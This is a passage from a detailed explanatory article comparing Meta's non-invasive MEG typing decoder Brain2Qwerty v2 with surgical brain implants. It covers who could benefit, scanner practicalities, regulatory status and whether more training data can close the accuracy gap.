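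The chance of medical harm from MEG is close to zero, so even a small benefit would justify trying it. The chance of benefit is uncertain, though, because nobody has shown that Brain2Qwerty v2 works for a person who can't move their fingers. Someone with advanced ALS who is deciding about surgery today therefore has to compare the implant with an eye tracker or a letter board. Waiting for a safer system is also risky, because the disease may take away the brain signals that any decoder would need.

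## Who could use each system, and where

Meta hopes that Brain2Qwerty will help the millions of people who can't communicate because of a brain lesion. But Meta trained v2 on data from healthy people pressing real keys, which most of the intended users can't do. According to The Next Web, people with limited movement might benefit, but fully locked-in people are unlikely to unless researchers rebuild the task around imagined movement.

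### From healthy typists to paralysed users

There are good reasons to think v2 could work for some paralysed people. Recordings from implants have shown that the motor cortex still produces distinct patterns for attempted finger movements years after paralysis, and v2 gets most of its signal from the same region. Some of the useful activity comes before the finger moves. *From Thought to Action* (2025), a companion study of the volunteers who typed for the first Brain2Qwerty, found that recordings from outside the skull capture the brain planning words, syllables and letters before each key press. A person who only attempts to type would presumably plan the sentence in much the same way.

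The lack of real keystrokes does not by itself prevent training v2, which requires the text of each sentence but not the time of each key press. A copy task supplies the text because the person tries to type a given sentence. Jude and colleagues trained their implant's decoder on attempted typing in this way.

A paralysed user can't provide a record of their own typing mistakes. *From Thought to Action* compared each typed sentence with the intended one and kept only the keystrokes that matched. If a paralysed user attempts to type "sister" but skips the "t", researchers can't tell, and the decoder learns from a wrong example.

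The main argument against transfer to paralysed users is that their signal may be too weak. Part of what v2 records may be the brain's response to the feel of each key, which a paralysed user would lack. After a complete spinal cord injury, sensations from the fingers no longer reach the brain. ALS mostly spares the sensory nerves, but they detect little from a finger that doesn't move.

Researchers could roughly estimate how much this feedback matters by retraining the decoder on the first version's public recordings, using only windows that end at the key press. The test would be imperfect because those windows would still contain feedback from the previous key, but a large drop in accuracy would suggest that the decoder relies on feedback.

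A weaker signal is costly because noise averages out slowly. If a brain response has amplitude *a* and the noise has standard deviation σ, then averaging *n* independent repetitions gives

signal-to-noise ratio = (a/σ) · √n.

If an attempted key press produced half the amplitude of a real one, the user would need four attempts, averaged together, to match the signal-to-noise ratio of one real press. Implants can lose some signal and still produce readable text, but v2 already makes many errors under favourable conditions, so it can tolerate much less loss.

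The volunteers' typing skill may also have helped. Dolan reports that everyone in the first study was a touch typist who had to show at least 80% accuracy without seeing their hands. Touch typists move the same finger in much the same way each time they type a given letter, which gives a decoder consistent examples. The two men with typing implants managed without this skill, but they could practise with a live decoder, which v2 can't yet offer.

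Training on healthy people first could reduce the recording time a patient needs. Jayalath and Parker Jones developed *MEG-XL*, a model that learns from 2.5 minutes of MEG at a time by reconstructing hidden parts of the signal. They then trained it to identify words people were hearing. It needed about one hour of recordings to match the accuracy that earlier methods reached with up to fifty hours.

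This result warrants some caution because *Technical Report MEG2text* later corrected defects in the released training and evaluation code. Adapting a model to another listener is also a smaller step than adapting it from healthy typists to someone whose fingers don't move. Still, it is far more realistic to ask a severely ill person to spend one hour in a scanner than ten.

### Attempted movement and inner speech without an implant

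Recordings from outside the skull can detect imagined movement. When someone moves a hand or imagines moving it, rhythmic activity over the motor cortex weakens, mainly on the side of the brain opposite that hand. *Low count of optically pumped magnetometers furnishes a reliable real-time access* (2024) measured this rhythm in nine people during real and imagined movements and found that, under optimal recording conditions, even a few magnetic sensors could provide signals good enough to control a device.

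However, detecting a movement is much easier than identifying a key. A choice between two options conveys at most 1 bit, while a choice among 30 keys can convey 4.9, so a user would need about five error-free two-way choices to type each character. If each choice took four seconds, the user would type three characters a minute, compared with T18's 110.

Other EEG systems do not rely on movement. The screen flashes or flickers letters, and the software detects the brain's response to the one the user is watching. These spellers have a stronger record with patients than v2 does, because people with ALS have used them at home. Dolan describes conventional non-invasive spellers as slow and mentally tiring, and many require enough eye control to look at the chosen letter.

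MEG research with patients has mostly involved small sets of phrases. In 2020, Debadatta Dash and colleagues asked people with ALS to imagine or speak one of five phrases. Their software identified the phrase with accuracy well above the 20% expected by chance, though lower than for healthy speakers. This shows that usable signals can survive in ALS, but decoding free writing is much harder than identifying one of five phrases.

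Inner speech, with no attempt to move, has been especially difficult to decode. In *Decoding non-invasive brain activity with novel deep-learning approaches*, an Oxford thesis that appeared online in 2025, Csaky (2023) tried to improve the chances of decoding it by recording a few people many times over several sessions, using EEG, MEG and, in some early recordings, room-temperature sensors. He describes the decoding results as mostly negative, which in this kind of experiment means the software usually did no better than guessing. Each person provided so many repetitions that a shortage of trials explains these results less convincingly than it would in a typical small study.

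Imagined speech is hard to decode partly because nobody can observe when an imagined word begins. Maghsoudi and Shamma (2026), in *Zero-Shot Imagined Speech Decoding via Imagined-to-Listened MEG Mapping*, give this uncertain timing, which varies between people and sessions, as one reason good data is scarce. They propose converting recordings of imagined speech into the form they would have if the person had heard the words, so that a decoder trained on listening, where the timing is known, can read them.

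The datasets are also tiny. In *Integrating Language Models into Listened and Imagined Speech Decoding from MEG* (2026), participants imagined two 27-second poems ten times each. This gave nine minutes of imagined speech per person, compared with ten hours of typing for each v2 volunteer. With only two poems, a decoder can also score well by working out which poem the person is reciting and how far they have got, without being able to recognise the same words in other sentences.

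Even decoding speech that people hear, with exact timing, remains hard. In *Unlocking Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*, Jayalath, Landau and Parker Jones wrote that earlier attempts to turn such recordings into text had not beaten chance on standard measures. Their own system did, scoring 1.4 to 2.6 times as high as previous work on BLEU, which counts how many short word sequences match the correct text. Yang and colleagues list a later MEG system that had ten hours of listening data per participant, the same amount of data as in the v2 experiment, and got 65.8% of characters wrong.

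v2's encoder gets 28% wrong, so its success depends heavily on the task as well as the scanner and the amount of data. (v2 also learned from all nine volunteers together, which accounts for some of the difference.) Its score is therefore no guide to how well MEG would decode imagined speech. Attempted typing is a more promising target, because it comes closest to what v2 already does.

### Which patients each system suits

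The table shows who has produced text or speech with each type of system so far.

| User | Implants | Brain2Qwerty v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy and able to type | not tested | nine volunteers, 39% of words wrong |
| Some remaining speech or movement | Casey Harrell and the Paradromics participant, among others | not tested |
| Little or no movement, intact language | T17, and a locked-in person with much less accurate results | not tested |
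| Damaged language areas | not shown | not shown |

People with some finger movement are the most similar to Meta's volunteers, so v2 has the best chance of working for them. But they also need it least, because anyone who can press keys can use a keyboard, perhaps with large keys or word prediction. If the fingers only twitch, detecting muscle activity with electrodes on the skin of the forearm may be cheaper than detecting the brain activity behind it with a scanner. v2 would mainly help people whose attempts to move produce a good brain signal but almost no muscle signal, and nobody has tested it with them.

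People who cannot move but have intact language have the most to gain. Implants can work for people with little or no visible movement, as T17 and the locked-in participant showed. However, the locked-in participant's many errors suggest that decoding gets harder as paralysis becomes more severe.

Damage to the brain's language areas can cause aphasia, which impairs the ability to find words, form sentences or understand them, and usually affects writing as well as speech. Roughly a third of people who have a stroke develop it. The systems compared here decode a sentence that the user has already put into words, so they can't supply words that the user is unable to find. The woman with the University of California, San Francisco implant had a stroke in the brainstem, which paralysed her but left her language intact.

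A language model might make communication worse for a person with aphasia. If the user attempts "spoon" when they mean "fork", the decoder could identify the word correctly and still produce the wrong message, in a fluent sentence that a carer has no reason to doubt. Meta's reference to brain lesions that prevent communication covers many people with aphasia, but the v2 results provide no evidence that the system could help them.

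The location of an injury also matters for people without aphasia. If a stroke has destroyed the hand area of the motor cortex, there is little activity there for an implant or a MEG decoder of finger movements to use. Someone with an intact mouth area might still be able to use a speech implant.

### The scanner and its possible replacements

A conventional MEG scanner costs about $2 million and needs a magnetically shielded room, very cold sensors and trained staff. Hospitals and research centres can use one scanner for many patients, which supports Meta's argument that implants are "difficult to scale" and that MEG could reach more people.

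The advantage disappears if people want to use the scanner for everyday communication. A scanner open for ten hours a day could serve ten people for an hour each, but only one person who used it as much as Harrell uses his implant. That person would also have to live beside the scanner or save what they wanted to say for an appointment.

Zhang and colleagues therefore see portable sensors as the route to clinical use, according to The Decoder. The best-known type is the optically pumped magnetometer (OPM), a small glass cell filled with vapour. Magnetic fields change how the vapour's atoms absorb laser light, so the sensor doesn't need liquid helium. It can sit in a lightweight helmet that moves with the head, which would remove one of the main difficulties for patients who can't keep still.

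OPMs can also sit closer to the brain. In a simple model, the magnetic field falls with the square of the distance. For a source 20 mm below the scalp, a sensor 7 mm above the scalp would measure (40/27)² ≈ 2.2 times the field measured by one 20 mm above it. Current OPMs tend to produce more noise than cooled sensors, so the improvement in the final signal is smaller than this and depends on the equipment.

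The number of sensors may not be a serious limit. The Decoder reports that v2 performed almost as well with half of them. The first study's scanner had 306 sensors, so half would be 153 if v2 used the same type. Losing some sensors should do little harm, because those at the same place pick up overlapping information and v2 relies mainly on one region of the brain.

This test makes a smaller helmet more plausible, but it used recordings from the original scanner with some sensors left out. It doesn't show that v2 works with OPMs, whose noise and position on the head are different. To show that, researchers would have to retrain the system and test it on new recordings from people wearing OPMs.

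Shielding is the harder problem, and it makes the complete system less portable than its sensors. Road to VR mentions smaller systems from the company Cerca that work at room temperature but still need a shielded environment. The nine-person OPM experiment also took place in shielded rooms, with additional equipment to suppress interference. Researchers have tried a cheaper arrangement, in which a metal cylinder replaces the room and sensors cover only part of the head. That could suit a decoder that relies on the motor cortex, but a person inside a cylinder can't easily eat, receive care or sit with their family.

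### Getting access to an implant

Implants are much easier to live with once they are in place, as Harrell's long use at home shows. However, implanting them requires a specialised surgical team, and users depend on engineers to update the software and fix faults.

Very few people can get a surgical brain implant. The latest counts for BrainGate, Neuralink and Paradromics add up to about 40 participants. Trials also select people by diagnosis, health and ability to attend study sessions, so someone who would benefit may live in the wrong country or be too ill to take part.

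Ease of use will matter for any system that reaches the market. Brown University notes that patients often find existing communication devices slow, error-prone and difficult, and that some abandon them. Patients could also abandon an implant that needs an engineer whenever the signal changes, even if it performs well in a copy task.

All the implants compared here are investigational, which means that people can receive them only through a study.

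| System | Status in December 2026 | Where people have used it |
|---|---|---|
| BrainGate implants | feasibility study | laboratory and home |
| Neuralink, cursor control | FDA has allowed a pivotal trial | laboratory and home |
| Neuralink, speech | early feasibility study | trial sessions |
| Paradromics | early feasibility study | trial sessions |
| Brain2Qwerty v2 | research software | MEG laboratory |

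Neuralink's cursor implant is the furthest along, but approval for controlling a computer would not automatically cover speech. Neuralink would still have to show that the speech decoder is accurate and reliable enough for its intended users.

Hospitals already use MEG scanners to locate the source of epileptic seizures and to plan brain surgery, but the scanners are cleared for diagnosis, not communication. A company that wanted to sell v2 as a medical device would need evidence from trials of the scanner and software together in paralysed users. Meta's announcement mentions no such trial.

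## Is the gap closing?

Claims about the gap vary, even among the people who built Brain2Qwerty v2. Meta described the system as "approaching levels of accuracy previously exclusive to" brain surgery and suggested that "data scaling alone" could narrow the remaining gap. In their abstract, released the same day, Zhang and colleagues described non-invasive systems as "still lagging behind" implants and expected more data to bridge the gap only "partially".

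Press reports vary in the same way. The Decoder's headline says that Meta's AI "is closing the gap with surgical implants", but its article says that the gap "remains large". A subheading in The Next Web reads "The surgeons are still ahead". i-SCOOP's *Brain2Qwerty v2 turns brain activity into typed sentences* calls the gap "smaller than expected".

Lévy and colleagues also made this claim about the first version, writing in 2025 that its results "narrow the gap". That version got 32% of characters wrong and needed the time of every key press. Both teams improved on earlier non-invasive systems, but whether the gap narrowed also depends on how much implants improved over the same period.

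### The same results in points and in ratios

The table compares a leading result of each kind from 2023 with one from 2026, using word error rate (WER).

| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-invasive | 92% (fMRI, listening to stories) | 39% (MEG, typing) |
| Implant | 23.8% (attempted speech) | 1.6% (attempted typing) |
| Difference | 68 points | 37 points |
| Ratio of errors | 3.9 | 24 |

The difference between the non-invasive and implant error rates nearly halved, but the ratio of the non-invasive rate to the implant rate grew sixfold. The non-invasive error rate fell by 53 percentage points, a 58% reduction, while the implant error rate fell by 22 points, a 93% reduction.

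The difference in word error rate (WER) shows how much accuracy a person gives up by avoiding surgery, now 37 more wrong words per hundred, down from 68. But it is a poor measure of whether non-invasive systems are catching up. An implant with a WER of 1.6% can improve by at most 1.6 points, so the difference will shrink whenever the non-invasive system improves by more than that. The ratio of the two error rates shows how many times more often the non-invasive system gets a word wrong, and that ratio has grown in the implants' favor.

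The ratio depends on the implant chosen. Casey Harrell's silent speech had a WER of 3.5%, which gives a ratio of 11 instead of 24. Even comparing the best of v2's nine healthy typists (22%) with Neuralink's announced result for one person's speech implant (5.8%) gives a ratio of 3.8, about the same as in 2023.

These figures come from such different tasks that neither measure tracks the same gap over time. In 2023, the non-invasive participants were listening, while the implant user was trying to speak. In 2026, healthy people pressed real keys, while a paralysed man with an implant attempted finger movements.

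The non-invasive starting point is especially weak. It comes from Tang, LeBel and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings*. They recorded each person for 16 hours, more than Meta did, but they designed their decoder to recover the gist of a story, so it scored badly on exact words. Much of the fall from 92% to 39% therefore reflects a change of task.

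### What more data could do

Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy improves "log-linearly" with the amount of data. This means that every doubling of the data improves the score by about the same number of points. For the character error rate (CER),

CER(H) = CER(H₀) − b · log₂(H / H₀),

where *H* is the hours of recordings, *H₀* is a starting amount and *b* is the number of points each doubling removes. Each improvement costs twice as much as the one before. The step from 20 to 40 hours takes 20 hours of recording, and the step from 90 to 180 takes 90.

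*Text Without Typing* reports that v2's encoder had a character error rate (CER) of roughly 50% with 20 hours of training data and 25% with 90. The CER therefore fell about 11.5 percentage points with each doubling of the data (2.17 doublings in all). If it kept falling at that rate, it would reach zero at about 400 hours. The Decoder gives the encoder's CER as 28% instead of 25%, which would mean a drop of about 10 points per doubling and a CER of zero at about 610 hours.

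Any decoder will make some errors on such a noisy signal, so the line has to flatten somewhere. The results so far can't show where, because quite different curves fit them. The table uses The Decoder's 28% and continues the trend in three ways. On the straight line, each doubling removes 10 percentage points. On the proportional curve, each doubling removes 23% of the remaining errors. The third curve levels off at a CER of 15%, a limit invented for this example.

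| Hours of data | Straight line | Proportional | Levels off at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 45 | 38% | 37% | 36% |
| 90 | 28% | 28% | 28% |
| 180 | 18% | 21% | 23% |
| 360 | 8% | 16% | 20% |
| 720 | below zero | 13% | 18% |

The three curves stay within about three points of each other over the range that Meta measured. A gap that small would be hard to detect with only nine volunteers, who differed a lot. At 360 hours, the curves are 12 points apart.

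A useful target is the 10.2% CER of participant T18's typing implant before its language model corrected the text, because that was low enough for a final WER of 1.6% at his best. The straight line reaches that target at about 300 hours, the proportional curve at about 1,200, and the third curve never does. Recording 300 hours from nine volunteers would take 34 hours each, which is a lot of scanning but possible. For 1,200 hours, Meta could record 120 people for ten hours each. Even with a CER of 10.2%, v2 might not match T18's WER, because its errors may be harder to correct.

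i-SCOOP reports a correlation of −0.93 between the amount of data and the CER, with no plateau, and concludes that data collection is the bottleneck rather than "fundamental signal limits". The figure appears among the first version's results, so it probably isn't v2's. A strong correlation also can't rule out a limit. Between 20 and 90 hours, the invented curve that levels off at 15% has a correlation of about −0.99 with the logarithm of the hours.

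Tory Green of io.net makes a similar argument in a post that InfoQ quotes. He thinks the limit is labelled data "from people wearing MEG headsets", and that such limits tend to disappear faster than people expect. Performance has not plateaued as data has increased, which suggests that the next round of recordings will help. Meta has also set up a $5 million fund for open datasets. But another limit could appear at 500 hours of recordings that is not visible at 90.

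A decoder can improve smoothly with more data without getting better at reading the brain, because it may instead be getting better at using a shortcut. *Decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings across 723 participants* (2024) reported roughly log-linear gains for a method that later turned out to rely heavily on word timing. This is less of a worry for v2 because it receives no keystroke windows.

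### More hours per person or more people

Researchers could add to the 90 hours of recordings by recording the same people for longer or by recording more people. If accuracy depends mainly on recordings of the user, a severely ill person would have to spend weeks in the scanner. If other people's recordings work almost as well, healthy volunteers could provide most of the data.

The v2 results support pooling recordings from different people. Adding the other eight volunteers' recordings to each person's own ten hours cut the median word error rate from 66.5% to 47.8%, or about six percentage points for each doubling of the total hours. Nobody has published a test in which one person types for 90 hours, so it isn't known whether that would have helped more.

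Research on other tasks gives conflicting answers:

- *Scaling laws for decoding images from brain activity* (2025) found that accuracy rose log-linearly with more recordings from the same person, while adding people to the EEG data brought no clear benefit.
- *Scaling Laws for EEG Decoding* (2026) cites an earlier EEG study by Bomatter and Gouk that reached the opposite conclusion, with more participants helping more than longer recordings.
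- *Scaling subjects in cross-modal alignment* (2026), which decoded videos from EEG, found log-linear gains from adding people and no sign of saturation. It offers an explanation for the conflict. The image study had at most 48 people in any group, and below about 50 the gains were too small for a study of that size to detect.

If typing from MEG followed the same pattern, Meta's nine volunteers would be far too few to show what a large group could add. That is far from certain, because the tasks and sensors are different and v2 already gained a lot from pooling data from nine people.

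Speech researchers have tried both approaches with MEG. Özdogan (2025), in *LibriBrain*, presented over 50 hours of recordings from a single listener and found that more training data substantially improved decoding. The same Oxford group later extended this to about 80 hours and added 32 people with about 40 minutes each. *The 2026 PNPL Competition* gives reference scores for both groups, for a task with 50 candidate words:

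| | Correct word ranked first | Correct word in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| One person, about 80 hours | 25.6% | 73% |
| Many people, 40 minutes or less each | 6.2% | 43% |
| Chance | 2% | 20% |

The person with 80 hours of recordings did far better, although the two groups used different models and word timing may have inflated both scores. So far, more hours of recordings from the same person seem very valuable for decoding heard speech.

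Pooling MEG recordings is difficult because brains, tasks and scanners differ. In *The Brain's Bitter Lesson*, Jayalath, Landau and colleagues addressed this with self-supervised learning, which does not require datasets to share the same labels. They trained on nearly 400 hours of MEG from different datasets, over four times Meta's total. If such recordings could teach a network the general structure of MEG signals, a typing decoder might need fewer typed sentences from each user. *MEG-XL* showed a similar reduction in the data needed from each person for decoding heard words, but nobody has shown one for paralysed people attempting to type.

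Any system meant to read inner speech is also limited by a lack of labelled data. Marquardt, Alchanat and Jain (2026), in *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG*, argue that researchers can't collect a dataset that pairs brain activity with a person's spontaneous inner monologue, because nobody else knows what the person was thinking. As a substitute, they recorded EEG from one person during about 240,000 word presentations in silent reading. Attempted typing avoids most of this problem because the researchers choose the sentence.

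### Does the signal itself set a limit?

The main argument for a ceiling is that sensors outside the head lose information, and training data can't bring it back. Suppose that two neighbouring keys produce sensor readings that are on average a distance *d* apart, with random noise of standard deviation σ. If the keys are equally common and the noise follows a bell curve, even a perfect decoder picks the wrong key with probability

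P = Φ(−d / 2σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When *d* equals σ, the decoder is wrong 31% of the time. At 2σ it is wrong 16% of the time, and at 4σ only 2%. More training data helps the software find the best dividing line between the two keys, but it doesn't move the readings further apart.

Spelling and context can still correct some of the remaining errors, so a limit on single-key accuracy does not set the same limit on sentence accuracy. The argument also doesn't establish where the limit is for MEG, and the evidence on that is indirect.

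In the first Brain2Qwerty study, using EEG instead of MEG roughly doubled the CER, which shows how much the sensors can matter. In the image study, a 7-tesla MRI scanner needed 57 trials to reach a score that took MEG about 2,300 and EEG about 5,000. MEG's accuracy rose more steeply with more data than that of any other device except the 7-tesla scanner, which makes MEG a good candidate for larger datasets even though its accuracy starts low.

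*The 2026 PNPL Competition* gives a more optimistic estimate of MEG's spatial precision, typically 5–10 mm and 2–4 mm at best, which it describes as comparable to electrodes on the brain's surface. But locating one source is easier than separating several that are active at once, and typing involves overlapping activity for different fingers, often within half a second. MEG also covers the whole brain, which helps with word meanings that are spread across the cortex, but probably less with finger movements.

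A plateau could also come from the software. *MEG2text* (Yang and Duan, 2026) raised the share of heard words that appeared among the decoder's top ten guesses from 47% to 64% without new recordings. Seven of those 17 points came from correcting two faults in the earlier code, and about four came from a better way of choosing between words. Someone looking only at the old score could have mistaken the effect of these faults for a limit of MEG.

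But the gain was narrower than it sounds. The new way of choosing between words barely changed how often the correct word ranked first, which stayed at about 12%. The system also processes overlapping windows together, so word timing may account for part of its score.

The other result comes from Madishetty, who decoded speech from facial muscle signals. His system got at least 20.9% of speech sounds wrong, however good the language model was. He attributes this to his own model and his data from one person, not to muscle signals in general, since another group's system had an error rate of 3.7% on different recordings. Likewise, if v2 stops improving at 200 hours, that may not be the limit of MEG, because a better encoder might improve it further.

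Repeating the same word is another way past a limit, because averaging reduces the noise. Five repetitions would lower the 31% error rate in the two-key example to about 13%. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* shows how well this can work for heard speech, using 200 short sentences of the kind a patient might need, made by joining separate recordings of single words. The table gives the results with one and with five recordings of each word.

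| | One recording | Five recordings |
|---|---|---|
| WER, simple care requests | 65.6% | 36.6% |
| WER, more varied sentences | 76.3% | 44.8% |
| Simple requests with no errors | 6.4% | 26.0% |

The researchers compare their best result with the 25.6% word error rate (WER) of the first speech implant for a paralysed person, in 2021. Their result is real progress for decoding heard speech, but the software had to be given the topic and the start time of each word. When a generic prompt replaced one that described patient communication, the WER rose from 36.6% to 55.2%.

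Repetition also slows communication. Someone who typed at 30 words per minute (wpm) but had to type everything five times would produce 6 wpm, about as fast as an eye-tracking keyboard.

Speech decoding from MEG is therefore well behind v2, and *The 2026 PNPL Competition* says that decoding speech without a fixed vocabulary remains out of reach. The paper also says there is "no clear path" for patients who can't move their fingers to use typing-based decoding. That is too pessimistic about attempted typing, which works with an implant, but the paper is right that nobody has shown it with MEG. If it is also right about patients, better results from healthy typists would narrow the gap in scores without helping those patients.

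### Implants are improving too

Zhang and colleagues' extrapolation shows how v2 might approach today's implants, but implants are also improving. The first speech implant for a paralysed person had a 50-word vocabulary in 2021. By 2024, Harrell's implant had a 125,000-word vocabulary and an error rate of 2.5%, a tenth of the earlier implant's. For comparison, *The 2026 PNPL Competition* cites error rates of 5–10% for people transcribing ordinary recorded speech on standard tests.

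Implants now make so few errors in copy tasks that their developers can gain more by improving speed and expanding what users can express. T18 almost tripled his average typing speed in two months, and Neuralink has announced 75 wpm for speech. Yang and colleagues list an implant that decodes both Spanish and English, with a 178-word vocabulary and a WER of 25%. They also describe a 2026 system that decodes a phrase and a gesture at the same time, so that an avatar can move while it speaks. In live copy trials with ten phrases and ten gestures, one participant got 70% of the phrases and 66% of the gestures right. This kind of work is still at an early stage, and those scores are far below those of the best text decoders.

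Implants can also benefit from more data. Neuralink's participants produce recordings by using their devices, whereas Meta has to book a scanner for every additional hour of recording. A portable MEG helmet could change that, but until one works with v2, Meta will find it much harder than Neuralink to double its data.
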